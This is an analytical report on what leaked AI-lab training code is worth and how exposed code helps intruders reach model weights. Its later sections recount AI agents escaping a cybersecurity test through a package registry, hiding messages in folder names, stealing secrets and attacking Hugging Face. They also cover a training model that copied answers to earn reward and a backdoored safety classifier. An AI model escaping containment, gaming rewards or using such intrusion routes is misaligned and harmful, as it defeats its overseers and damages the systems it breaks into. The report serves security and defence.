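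The AliceAI team also found that such a formula doesn't transfer well. After a rough adjustment for the different schedules, Laguna's formula predicted a best learning rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, while the team's own formula gave 5.1 × 10⁻⁴, about 60% higher. The team's fit also depended strongly on which text it used to measure the loss. A competitor would therefore want the surrounding code as well, since it shows the schedule and the test data. But *Predictable Scale* reports a fairly flat region around the best settings, so a slightly wrong rate does little harm. The exact rate is probably less useful to a competitor than the method for finding a good one.

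Data mixtures and filters also help a model learn more from the same computation. A mixture sets how much of the training text comes from each source, such as web pages, code or scientific papers, and filters remove text that teaches the model little. For V4, DeepSeek removed web pages that looked mass-produced by software or built from templates, and favored long documents such as scientific papers. To choose between two mixtures, a lab can train a small model on each and compare the models, which uses a lot of computation when there are dozens of sources. The data preparation code contains the results of those comparisons. A competitor could apply the same filters to public web pages but couldn't reproduce the part of a mixture that relies on licensed or private text.

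### Environments and graders

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempts more likely. Each task needs an environment, such as a simulated computer with a broken program to repair, and a grader, which scores the attempt. A bad grader harms training because the model learns whatever earns a high score, including tricks that don't solve the task.

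DeepSeek used simple rules and software tests to grade tasks with answers that are easy to check. For other tasks, its staff wrote scoring guides and the model did the grading. DeepSeek trained the model to grade as well as to answer, which the company says reduced the need for human scoring. It trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate more than ten of them.

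*DeepSeek-V4* describes this method but doesn't include the full set of tasks and rubrics. These might be the easiest part of a closed lab's repository to reuse, because an environment for repairing programs can work with almost any model that can write code. Running the tasks still requires a lot of supporting software. A single DeepSeek cluster runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, the isolated computers in which models attempt tasks, at once.

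### Keeping thousands of chips busy

GPUs spend part of their time waiting for data, so they never reach their peak speed for a whole run. The number of chip-hours a run needs is

chip-hours = total operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak in use)

If better software raises the share of the chips' computing capacity in use from 30% to 45%, a lab can train the same model with a third fewer chip-hours, since 0.30 ÷ 0.45 is two-thirds. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours. A competitor whose software reached only two-thirds of DeepSeek's share would have needed about 4 million for the same run.

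Much of the time GPUs spend waiting in a mixture-of-experts model comes from sending tokens between the GPUs that hold different experts. In V3, this communication would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe, in which GPUs send data for one part of the work while computing another. It also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, because connections between machines were about a third as fast as connections within a machine. These choices suited DeepSeek's cluster, and a competitor with different hardware would have to adapt them.

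For V4, DeepSeek divided the experts into small groups, and the GPUs start computing each group as soon as its data arrives. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this made the model 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the technique in general use, and up to 1.96 times as fast in tasks such as reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has published the code for this technique.

Recovery software matters because GPUs often fail in large clusters, and DeepSeek also interrupts jobs when more urgent ones need the hardware. During reinforcement learning, its program saves every token as the model writes it, so that an interrupted answer can continue where it stopped. Restarting interrupted answers would waste computation and teach the model to write shorter answers, because those are more likely to finish before an interruption. A competitor could easily overlook this bias, because a program that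 restarted answers would appear to recover normally.

### What the GPU-hours leave out

The 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3 consist of 2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, which change or remove one part of a method to see its effect. The main text of *DeepSeek-V4* gives no GPU-hour total. Multiplying active weights by training tokens suggests that V4-Pro's pretraining took about three times the arithmetic of V3's, not counting attention.

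Experiments and other development work can use more computing than the final training run. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimates that final runs accounted for a minority of research and development computing at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The final run was the larger part for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. Its team still used over 160,000 GPU-hours on experiments and debugging, more than half as many as the final run took, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the team's own account.

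Training code can spare a competitor some experiments because it contains the choices that came out of them. *From Base to Reasoning Model*, by the AI company Pluralis, reports that one researcher reproduced the main stages of post-training on a single machine in weeks, mostly by following SmolLM3's public recipe. This is a company's account of its own work and covers only post-training, so it is weak evidence of how much a recipe would help with a trillion-parameter model. MiniMax and Z.ai still use more computing for experiments than for final runs, despite the published research they can copy.

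### What code records that papers omit

*DeepSeek-V4* leaves out small details of the model's attention for simplicity and refers readers to DeepSeek's released code for running the model for those details. That code doesn't cover training, and the paper omits several training settings that a competitor would need. Those settings would normally be in DeepSeek's configuration files and training scripts.

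| Part of the method | Published | Not published |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size for V4-Pro | Rises from a "small size" to 94.4 million tokens | The starting size and how fast it rises |
| Training before the switch to selective attention | 1 trillion tokens for V4-Flash; longer for V4-Pro | The length for V4-Pro |
| Data mixture | More than 32 trillion tokens, including mathematics, code, web pages and long documents | The share of each source |
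| Response to sudden jumps in the loss | An automatic detector goes back a short way and changes how the router works for "a certain period" | What triggers it and how long the change lasts |
| Combining the specialists | More than ten, each with its own importance | The importance of each |

A repository's history also shows what a lab tried and abandoned, which can help a competitor avoid the same mistakes. Papers rarely report negative results, but *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes one in an appendix. DeepSeek tried a simpler way of scaling 8-bit numbers, in blocks of 128 by 128, for the gradients that pass backward through the network. A 16-billion-parameter model trained this way for about 300 billion tokens diverged.

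Repeating that one experiment would be cheap for a large lab. Scaling V3's rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens down to the smaller model gives a cost of less than $50,000, even if all 16 billion weights were active. But a lab may have run thousands of failed experiments, and some problems appear only in large models, where each failure costs far more. Knowing what failed also saves time, which may matter more than computing costs to a competitor with plenty of chips.

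A repository's history may not show why an experiment failed. Labs often keep results in a separate logging service, as Ai2 does, so the repository might show only that someone added a feature in March and removed it in April. Comments and descriptions of changes can supply the reason. A title such as "Remove block scaling for gradients, diverges after 300B tokens" would reveal the result. Titles are a form of metadata, and OpenAI said Hacktron's session had read a limited amount of metadata. An intruder could therefore learn something from titles without opening a file.

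Fixes for training failures are among the most useful entries in the history. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training SmolLM3, points out that published reports show only what worked and leave out the debugging. Hugging Face's team had trained SmolLM3 on 1 trillion of a planned 11 trillion tokens when it noticed the model was doing worse than expected. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the program had split the model's matrices across several GPUs but used the same random seed (the number that determines a sequence of random values) on each. The team fixed this with one line of code that added the GPU's number to the seed, but it had to restart the whole run.

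OpenAI may have had a similar experience with GPT-4. *notes on pretraining parallelisms*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, repeats a claim that a bug slowed the model's early training because GPUs added up their results in a 16-bit format. The claim is hearsay, but 2,048 + 1 does give 2,048 in that format. The gaps between large numbers are too wide, so small contributions to a large sum can disappear. DeepSeek avoided this kind of error in V4 by adding up gradients in 32 bits, though it sent them between GPUs as 16-bit numbers.

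DeepSeek-V4 also had problems that V3's published method would not have prevented. V3's loss never jumped in a way that required going back to an earlier checkpoint, but V4's jumped repeatedly, and going back helped only for a while. DeepSeek found two remedies. The first chooses experts using slightly older weights, which adds about 20% to the running time, so the program turns it on only after a jump. The second limits certain values inside each expert, some of them to between −10 and 10. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either works. A competitor who couldn't read about them would probably have to find them by trial and error, during a run that occupies thousands of GPUs.

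### Training, serving and client code

Serving code has to build the network before running it, so it reveals the architecture and the number formats. For V4, that would include the number of experts and how the model compresses attention. Serving code doesn't need the optimizer, the learning rates, the data mixture or the graders.

Serving code mostly shows a competitor how to lower the cost per answer. For example, when many requests begin with the same long document, a server can store the model's records of that document and reuse them. DeepSeek's V4 makes this harder because its layers store different kinds of records, so LMSYS (2026), a group that develops serving software, wrote a new caching system for it. Uncompressed records take up about eight times as much space as compressed ones, and DeepSeek uses three methods for saving the uncompressed ones to disk. A competitor with this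 code could serve its own model more cheaply, but it wouldn't learn how to train a better one. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception because the model has to write millions of attempts during training, and faster serving code makes those cheaper too.

A client program mainly reveals product design, though parts of the code hint at how the model was trained. For example, a client has to describe tools in a format the model can use reliably, and the lab has probably trained the model on that format. But the client doesn't contain the tasks, graders or settings used in that training.

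If an intruder has read only part of a monorepo that holds training, serving and product code, the quickest way for the lab to tell which kind was exposed is to check the file paths in the access logs.

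## How to estimate what a leaked efficiency technique is worth

The value of a leaked efficiency technique depends on who gets it. A lab about to spend $300 million on a training run could save $200 million with a technique that cuts the necessary computation to a third, while someone without chips would save nothing. Two short formulas give a first estimate, one in money and one in time, but their inputs are very uncertain.

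### Money and time

The compute multiplier, m, is the factor by which a technique cuts the computation needed for a given level of performance. A run that would cost C without the technique costs C/m with it, so

saving = C − C/m = C(1 − 1/m)

For a $300 million run and m = 3, the saving is $200 million. Raising m from 3 to 10 adds only another $70 million, because a lab can't save more than the run would have cost. The size of the run matters more. At the rental price DeepSeek used, a multiplier of 3 would have saved the company only about $3.7 million on V3.

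To estimate the time gained, suppose that the recipient's own efficiency grows by a factor g each year. After t years it has improved by a factor of g^t, so it matches the technique when g^t = m. Solving for t gives

time gained = ln(m) ÷ ln(g) years

For m = 3, the recipient gains 12 months if g is 3, about 7 months if g is 6 and about 5 months if g is 16. A recipient that improves quickly gains less time because it would soon have made the same progress anyway.

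These estimates assume that:

- the multiplier is as large on the recipient's hardware, and at its scale, as in the lab that developed the technique
- the recipient doesn't already use the technique or an equivalent
- adopting the technique costs nothing
- the recipient keeps improving at the rate g from its new, higher level

A lab may already have much of what it steals. For example, the 30% speedup from Ai2's 8-bit option would save about $69 million on a $300 million run. But the option is public, and a lab training at that scale has almost certainly adopted something similar.

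Multiplying the gains from every technique in a stolen repository is also a mistake. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several improvements to language models separately and then together. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but the combined gain was 7.9.

Training and serving need separate multipliers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives multi-query attention a training multiplier of 1, meaning no gain. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a model needs while it writes an answer, so for a technique like this, C should be the cost of serving the model.

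### How fast labs improve without stealing

Most estimates of g measure how much less computation is needed each year to reach a fixed level of performance. They usually include gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, is the starting point for much later work. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula in which every parameter and every token of training text becomes more effective each year. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, roughly a factor of 3 a year. The 95% interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months.

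That figure is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only pretraining and ends in 2023. It also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI's 2026 review *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

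*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. It measured how capability rises with computation among models that share a training recipe, then attributed the rest of the rise over time to better methods. This gave a g of about 6. The estimate relies on only three model families, each with four models and all from Meta's Llama series, and the families gave results from 1 to 50. Following the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, gave 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

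A lab could also keep its budget and train a better model instead of saving money. On their scale, capability rises by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of the increase in computation, so m = 3 adds about 0.18 units. The most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year, so the lab would gain about 4 months on them. This is shorter than the 7 months from the formula at g = 6 because the leading labs also keep adding chips.

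The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published a much higher estimate the same month. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the training computation needed to match an earlier model's score falls. For each of several scores, it finds the models that reached that score with record-low training computation and fits a line through them. The median result is a factor of 16 a year, while a weighted average gives nearly 60. The author's best guess is 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

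This method's results depend heavily on a few models. One score level gave a factor of 30,000. In the comments under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong, a reader suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training had caused the high result. The author removed them, and the average factor fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The reader withdrew the claim but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. Both agreed that a factor of 3 was too low for catch-up progress.

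*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, autumn 2026) gives a lower estimate. Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data multiplied efficiency by 12.0 over the period, and better recipes multiplied it by 3.7. Together they improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, again far less than the product of the separate gains (44).

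Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four estimates of efficiency progress into a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. His main input is the fall in the computation needed to run a model with a given score on graduate-level science questions, so his figure suits leaked serving code better than leaked training code. He notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

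| Estimate | What it covers | g | Range given | Months gained at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2026 | Pretraining of small models with public methods | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | 29 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly running finished models | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | 14 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.8 to 5.3 | 12 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 | 7 |
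| Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess from a review, including post-training | 10 | 2 to 50 | 6 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models | 16 | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | 5 |

Reports that quote a single range can hide this disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60. Estimates that agree may not support each other. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about 4 in 2025, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this guess and two similar published figures describe quite different things.

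The right g depends on the recipient. A lab well behind the leaders can use published methods and learn from the leaders' models, so a catch-up rate fits it best. At that rate, a multiplier of 3 gains it perhaps five months. A lab near the front has fewer people to copy, so a g of 3 to 6 seems more reasonable, and the same multiplier gains it 7 to 12 months.

### Weights compared with techniques

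Stolen weights give the thief one finished model without the training run or the research behind it, though the thief still needs enough hardware to run it. Stolen techniques can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but producing even the first one takes chips, data, staff and months of training.

A set of weights loses value as other people learn to train an equally good model for less. If g is the factor by which that cost falls each year, a model that cost $300 million to train would cost $100 million to match a year later if g is 3, and about $19 million if g is 16. A technique can gain value if its owner's training budgets grow. For a lab that plans three runs costing $300 million, $600 million and $1.2 billion, a technique that cuts training costs by a factor of 3 would save $1.4 billion, as long as it stays useful and the lab wouldn't have found it anyway.

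The division isn't quite that clean, because a thief can also use stolen weights to produce training text for later models.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that labs should guard algorithmic secrets as closely as weights. He estimated that algorithms were improving roughly threefold a year (about half an order of magnitude). At that pace, a two-year lead in methods is worth as much as a cluster ten times the size, and a four-year lead as much as one a hundred times the size. He thought that labs were already developing the key methods for human-level AI and that these would leak to China within a year or two unless security improved. He expected weights to become critical later, once a model could do AI research itself, so secrets needed protection sooner, even though a theft of weights at that later point might be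 the worse disaster.

The research organization RAND took the opposing view in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which gave priority to weights. A model's weights combine the results of its computing, data and methods, so a thief who takes them needs none of the three. This matters most when the thief is a criminal group or a small state that could never train such a model. Weights are also easier to protect than secrets, because they are large and a lab can keep them in a few places, while hundreds of employees may know a secret that fits in one sentence. That is a good reason to expect more from money spent on protecting weights, but it doesn't make the secrets less valuable.

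*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides some support for the weights-first view. It analyzes 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using one benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning. More training computation explained 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models. Over the same period, the training computation of the top model rose by a factor of nearly 5,000, while methods that spread across the field improved efficiency by a factor of 7.5. A thief gets the benefit of all that computation by taking the weights, but not by taking the code.

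The same study found large differences among smaller models. DeepSeek used computation 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Microsoft's figure is probably due largely to its Phi models, which it trained on text written by other models, so the figure may reflect data more than code. Even within a single company, some models used computation about 40 times as efficiently as others.

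I think the 80% to 90% figure also understates what secrets contribute at the frontier, because some of the most valuable ones make larger training runs possible. Patel and Han point out that much research on model design has removed obstacles to scale, such as unstable training and memory limits. DeepSeek's two fixes for jumps in V4's loss are examples. If a lab steals such a fix and completes a run ten times larger, a statistical analysis will attribute the improvement to computation.

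Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for a thief that already has a large cluster, such as a rival lab or a government with its own chips. Weights are worth far more than an efficiency technique to most other thieves.

### What lowers the estimate

A technique that triples efficiency in a very large training run may do much less in a small one. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of notable models in 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early form of the transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 352. On a logarithmic scale, that switch and a better balance between model size and training text made up 88%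 of the gains they could account for.

A recipient with a small cluster should therefore use a smaller m. But the recipients with the most money at stake have large clusters and would get most of the gain. They would also save the cost of finding out which ideas work at scale, since small experiments can't show this. The extrapolation is uncertain because the largest model in these experiments had about 29 million parameters.

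Engineers learn when to trust an early result, when to stop a run and which warning signs to ignore, and little of this reaches a repository. The training settings do reach it, and they can determine whether a method works at all. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with an older optimizer once batches grew beyond a certain size. They cite later work in which the right settings nearly closed the gap between that optimizer and its usual replacement. Someone with the configuration files would have had those settings from the start.

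**Code that fits one cluster.** This objection is strong for kernels and communication schedules like DeepSeek's, which need rework on different hardware. It is much weaker for data filters, optimizers and learning rates, which reduce the computation itself. Subtracting the cost of adapting the code from the saving is a simple correction. Spending $10 million to adapt a technique with m = 1.3 makes sense before a $300 million run, where the technique saves $69 million before that cost, but not before a $6 million run.

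If better methods replace a technique after a year, it saves money only on that year's runs. But a high g doesn't prove that techniques go out of date quickly. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models that use the same method with more computation each year. The models' advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of 2. The comparison with the LSTM looks like rapid progress even though nobody has invented anything new. Labs also still use the transformer, which dates from 2017.

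A competitor might discover the same technique on its own or read about it in a paper. Many data improvements look especially easy to rediscover through small experiments, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Patel and Han cite, suggested that automated researchers could run such tests. Rediscovery limits how long the saving lasts, which the time formula already roughly accounts for. The leak still has some value, because a lab that knows which of a hundred ideas worked can skip testing the other ninety-nine.

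A competitor can get the technique more cheaply by hiring people who know it, since even a very high salary is small next to a saving of $200 million. These people can also explain why the technique works and what failed before it. Recruiting them is legal, although using a former employer's trade secrets may not be. But one person knows only part of a large codebase and may refuse to pass secrets on.

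Training on a rival's outputs, a form of distillation, may be cheaper still. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. That is a multiplier of more than 30, not counting the computation used to train the teacher. Distillation also helps to explain why catch-up rates are so high. For a lab well behind the leaders, it could easily be worth more than a stolen technique with m = 3.

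For a lab that wants to lead, distilling a rival's model is a poor substitute for stealing its training technique. According to Epoch AI, distillation makes existing capabilities cheaper to reach but doesn't let a lab reach higher ones with the largest amount of computation anyone has used. The rival can also cut off access to its model, whereas a stolen technique keeps working. Anthropic reportedly cut off access for OpenAI's employees, according to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

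A rough calculation can take several of these objections into account. Suppose a technique has m = 3 at the lab that developed it but only 2 at the recipient's scale. The recipient plans a $300 million run, has a 50% chance of getting the technique to work, and must spend $20 million to try:

0.5 × $300 million × (1 − 1/2) − $20 million = $55 million

With these invented inputs, the result is still large, but just over a quarter of the $200 million from the simple formula. For a lab planning a $6 million run, the same calculation gives a loss of $18.5 million.

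### The Mistral asking price

A seller asked $25,000 for about 450 of Mistral's repositories, but that price is poor evidence of what training code is worth. A technique that cut the cost of a $300 million run by 1% would save $3 million, or 120 times the asking price. The low price might mean that the files held nothing useful to a competitor, which would fit Mistral's statement that the incident didn't affect its core repositories.

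A thief would probably have to sell even valuable code cheaply. The buyers who could save the most are large labs, and most of them wouldn't risk a criminal case or a lawsuit by dealing with an anonymous seller. Buyers also can't check the files properly before paying, and nothing stops the seller from selling the same files to their competitors. The price mostly reflects what the people willing to buy under these conditions would pay, so it is a poor measure of the damage to a company that has lost its training code.

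## How exposed code helps an attacker reach further

An attacker can use exposed code to get into other systems, including the ones that hold the weights. The code or its history may contain credentials that still work. Deployment files show where the weights are and which accounts can load them. Anyone with the source can also search it for flaws, a task now partly automated with AI models. An attacker who can change the code may be able to run their own program on machines that load the weights, even though the weights are not in any repository.

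### Credentials that still work

Programmers are supposed to keep passwords and keys in a separate, protected service, but they sometimes type them into a file to get something working. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports such secrets in 32.2% of internal repositories in 2025, against 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian sells software that finds secrets, and it doesn't describe the internal repositories behind the figure, so 32.2% is only a rough guide. If Mistral's 450 repositories were typical, about 145 would contain a secret. A monorepo is presumably much more likely to contain one.

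According to GitGuardian, internal repositories tend to accumulate the most important credentials, such as those for databases, cloud accounts and the continuous integration (CI) systems that automatically build and test code. In October 2025 a criminal group took 570 GB from 28,000 repositories on a server that Red Hat, a software company, used for consulting work. The group claimed that credentials in those files had let it into the systems of Red Hat's customers.

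Searching only a repository's current files can miss leaked secrets. The security company Wiz searched the public repositories of the companies on Forbes' list of 50 leading AI firms, including old versions, deleted copies and the logs of automated jobs. It found leaked secrets at 65% of the firms that use GitHub, according to SecurityWeek. ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* reports that Shay Berkovich, a researcher at Wiz, said some of the leaks could have exposed training data or private models, though he was not describing a known theft.

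Leaked credentials often still work years later. GitGuardian retested credentials that had worked in 2022 and found that 64% still worked in January 2026. They had been in public repositories, where anyone could have copied them during those four years. Companies put off replacing a key because copies of it sit in build systems, other repositories and packaged software, and anything still using the old key will stop working.

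Tools that handle code hold credentials too. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (2026) describes a flaw in Codex that could have exposed its GitHub tokens.

### A map to the weights

When a serving program starts, it requests a particular set of weights from the weight store. It uses a service account, an identity for a program instead of a person, and the store checks whether that account may read the weights. The deployment files usually contain the address of the weights and the name of the account, and often the rule that gives the account access.

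An attacker can use these files to identify the few accounts and machines to target, out of perhaps thousands, although the address alone doesn't give access to the store. Without the files, the attacker would have to try many systems, and failed attempts can set off alarms.

Attackers look for this kind of information. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's August technical report on the incident, on July 11 the agents went through the source code of a Hugging Face storage component and the settings that controlled who could access what, which OpenAI classes as reconnaissance.

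### Flaws that are easier to find

Hacktron's break-in began on July 23, when rootxharsh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a copy of the forum software and asked it to inspect the image-processing component. The model found that some security fixes were missing.

That component was open source, so anyone could study it. An attacker with a stolen repository could ask a model to do the same with private code, which fewer outsiders have examined. But Hacktron's researchers chose the target and the component themselves, so this is evidence that a model speeds up skilled attackers, not that it replaces them.

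Keeping the code private gives limited protection. OpenAI's agents found several previously unknown flaws in a commercial product, though OpenAI doesn't say whether they had the product's source code. The agents also adapted a published attack on Linux to the machine they were on.

The lab has an advantage because it can search its own code with the same models before anyone steals it, and OpenAI says it is building tools to do this regularly. Each fix makes a stolen copy less useful. But an attacker may need only one serious flaw that the lab has missed or not yet fixed.

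### From write access to the weights

Programs that train, test or serve a model have to load its weights, so the weight store must give them read access. Any code that runs inside such a program can use the same access, so an attacker whose code runs there may not need a password for the store.

Getting code to run there normally takes several steps, with a check before each:

| What the attacker can do | What it gives the attacker | Check before the next step |
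|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Credentials, addresses, flaws | Permission to propose changes |
| Propose a change | A suggestion that others can see | Approval by another engineer, and automated tests |
| Merge the change | Altered code in the main version | The build system, which should accept only approved code |
| Get it built | A finished program that includes the change | Approval to release it, and a check that machines run only official builds |
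| Have it executed | Everything the program is allowed to read or send | Limits on the program's permissions and network connections |

Hacktron's pull request at OpenAI stopped at the second row. To reach the weights this way, an attacker in the same position would need an OpenAI employee to approve a harmful change, and would then have to wait for the company to build and release it. The attacker would also have to get terabytes of weights out of the network.

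A reviewer can miss a harmful line in a large change, and some attacks bypass the reviewer. CI systems often test a proposed change before anyone approves it, so they run the proposer's code. OpenAI's agents used this route at Hugging Face on July 13. With a stolen key, they altered a private repository and opened a draft pull request. The CI system ran their code, which sent a signal over the network. Someone then closed the request and deleted the branch without merging anything. How much an attacker gains this way depends on what the CI machine can access. If its tests load a real checkpoint, the machine needs access to the weight store, and a proposed change alone could be enough to reach the weights.

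A lab may let researchers run unmerged code on the training cluster so they can test ideas before submitting the code for review. An attacker who controls a researcher's account could then run code there without going through the review and release steps.

An attacker can also replace the finished program without changing the repository. Companies usually package a program with everything it needs to run in a file called a container image. On July 9, OpenAI's agents got their own image stored under the name of a trusted one. Any machine that requested the trusted image could have received and run theirs instead. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did.

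### The registry that connected isolated machines

The agents made that swap in a package registry, a server that stores software for other machines to install. OpenAI's test machines had no direct internet access but still needed to install packages, so the company ran an internal registry for them using the product Artifactory. The machines could reach the registry, and the registry could reach the internet to fetch new packages, so it linked the machines to each other and to the internet.

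Agents began using the first link in May 2026. On May 12 one of them left a file in the registry to ask whether other agents had some data it was missing. It didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential that let them write to the registry. By May 26 agents had found a flaw that let them make the registry send requests to outside addresses, and a month later they used another flaw to become administrators.

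A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced the activity to the registry, but on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test. On July 4 the agents' traffic overloaded the registry. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it knew about and withdrew the shared credential. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, the company believed it had fixed the problem. On July 8, two days after the rebuilt registry came online, agents were on the internet again and leaving messages in folder names.

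The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used the registry to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

In early July, OpenAI fixed particular flaws but left the link in place, and the agents found new flaws in it. After the attack, the company removed Artifactory from that environment completely. To check whether its weight-loading machines are isolated, a lab should therefore list every service they share with other machines, and then everything those services can reach. A package registry deserves particular attention because it also supplies code that the machines run.

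### What the agents reached at OpenAI

Agents also targeted OpenAI's own systems. On July 19, they took CI tokens from a machine they had compromised, then used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets storage service, including the registry's master keys and credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They also gained full control of a cluster, a group of machines that run software together.

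According to OpenAI's report, the monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and the secrets were read at 14:43. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

The agents therefore reached many credentials. OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents reached its source code or model weights, but it says the incident didn't affect customer data or its products. The agents are known to have downloaded four private repositories, all of which belonged to Hugging Face.

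OpenAI locked down one family of models afterwards. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the other available copies and began changing their encryption keys. The lockdown isn't evidence that anyone stole the weights, because these models were behind most of the attack and the company had reason to restrict them either way.

Almost everything known about July 19 comes from OpenAI. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but the review by Wijk and colleagues stopped at July 13 and did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

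### Tampering as a separate harm

An attacker who can change code or data might alter what the model learns instead of stealing its weights. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains why this is hard to detect. People can read the code that determines what ordinary software does, but a model learns its behavior from training data. A few harmful examples can change that behavior without leaving an obvious trace in the finished weights.

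*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists several places where a rogue employee or AI model could interfere: synthetic training text, reinforcement-learning environments, evaluations, the training code and the models that grade answers. Most of these are in a lab's repositories or in storage that the code can write to. A grader is an especially efficient target because changing one rule affects every attempt the grader scores.

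OpenAI's report describes an accidental flaw in a training environment. An agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but the flaw let it write files to the place where the original was stored, and it used this access to copy the answer. The training program rewarded the copy. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A saboteur could introduce the same flaw on purpose, and it would look like an ordinary bug.

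Safeguards are also exposed, including the classifiers that many labs use to screen requests and answers. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 harmful training examples were enough to give such a classifier a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it let through content it would otherwise block. The classifier otherwise worked nearly as well as before, so people testing it for weaknesses could easily have missed the change.

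More ambitious sabotage would produce a model that secretly works for an outsider. *AI Integrity* (2026) concludes that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme in this way, but may gain these abilities soon. A backdoored classifier doesn't need any of them, so simple tampering is already a practical concern.

Someone with access to deployment could make the company serve a different model without interfering with training. This might require changing only one line in a deployment file. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* puts preventing such swaps, including changes to a model's standing instructions, first among the security measures it recommends for AI companies.

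Limits on outgoing data don't prevent tampering, because the attacker sends in a small amount of data and takes nothing out. Tampering is easier to reverse than theft, since a lab can retrain from a clean checkpoint, but only if it discovers the change and can tell when it happened.

### What to do first after an exposure

The order matters because an intruder who still has access can undo each later step. A lab should also save the logs and affected disks before rebuilding anything, as OpenAI did when it took the registry offline in July.

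1. **Revoke tokens and end sessions.** This includes tokens that belong to coding agents and connected apps, and any accounts the intruder created. On July 20 OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had made.

2. **Rotate credentials.** The lab replaces every key the intruder could have read, including those in old commits. Deleting a key from the code does nothing to a copy. Keys that sign other tokens come first. On July 19 agents in a separate test found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the registry, and used it to make themselves a new administrator token. Revoking tokens one at a time can't stop an intruder who can make more.

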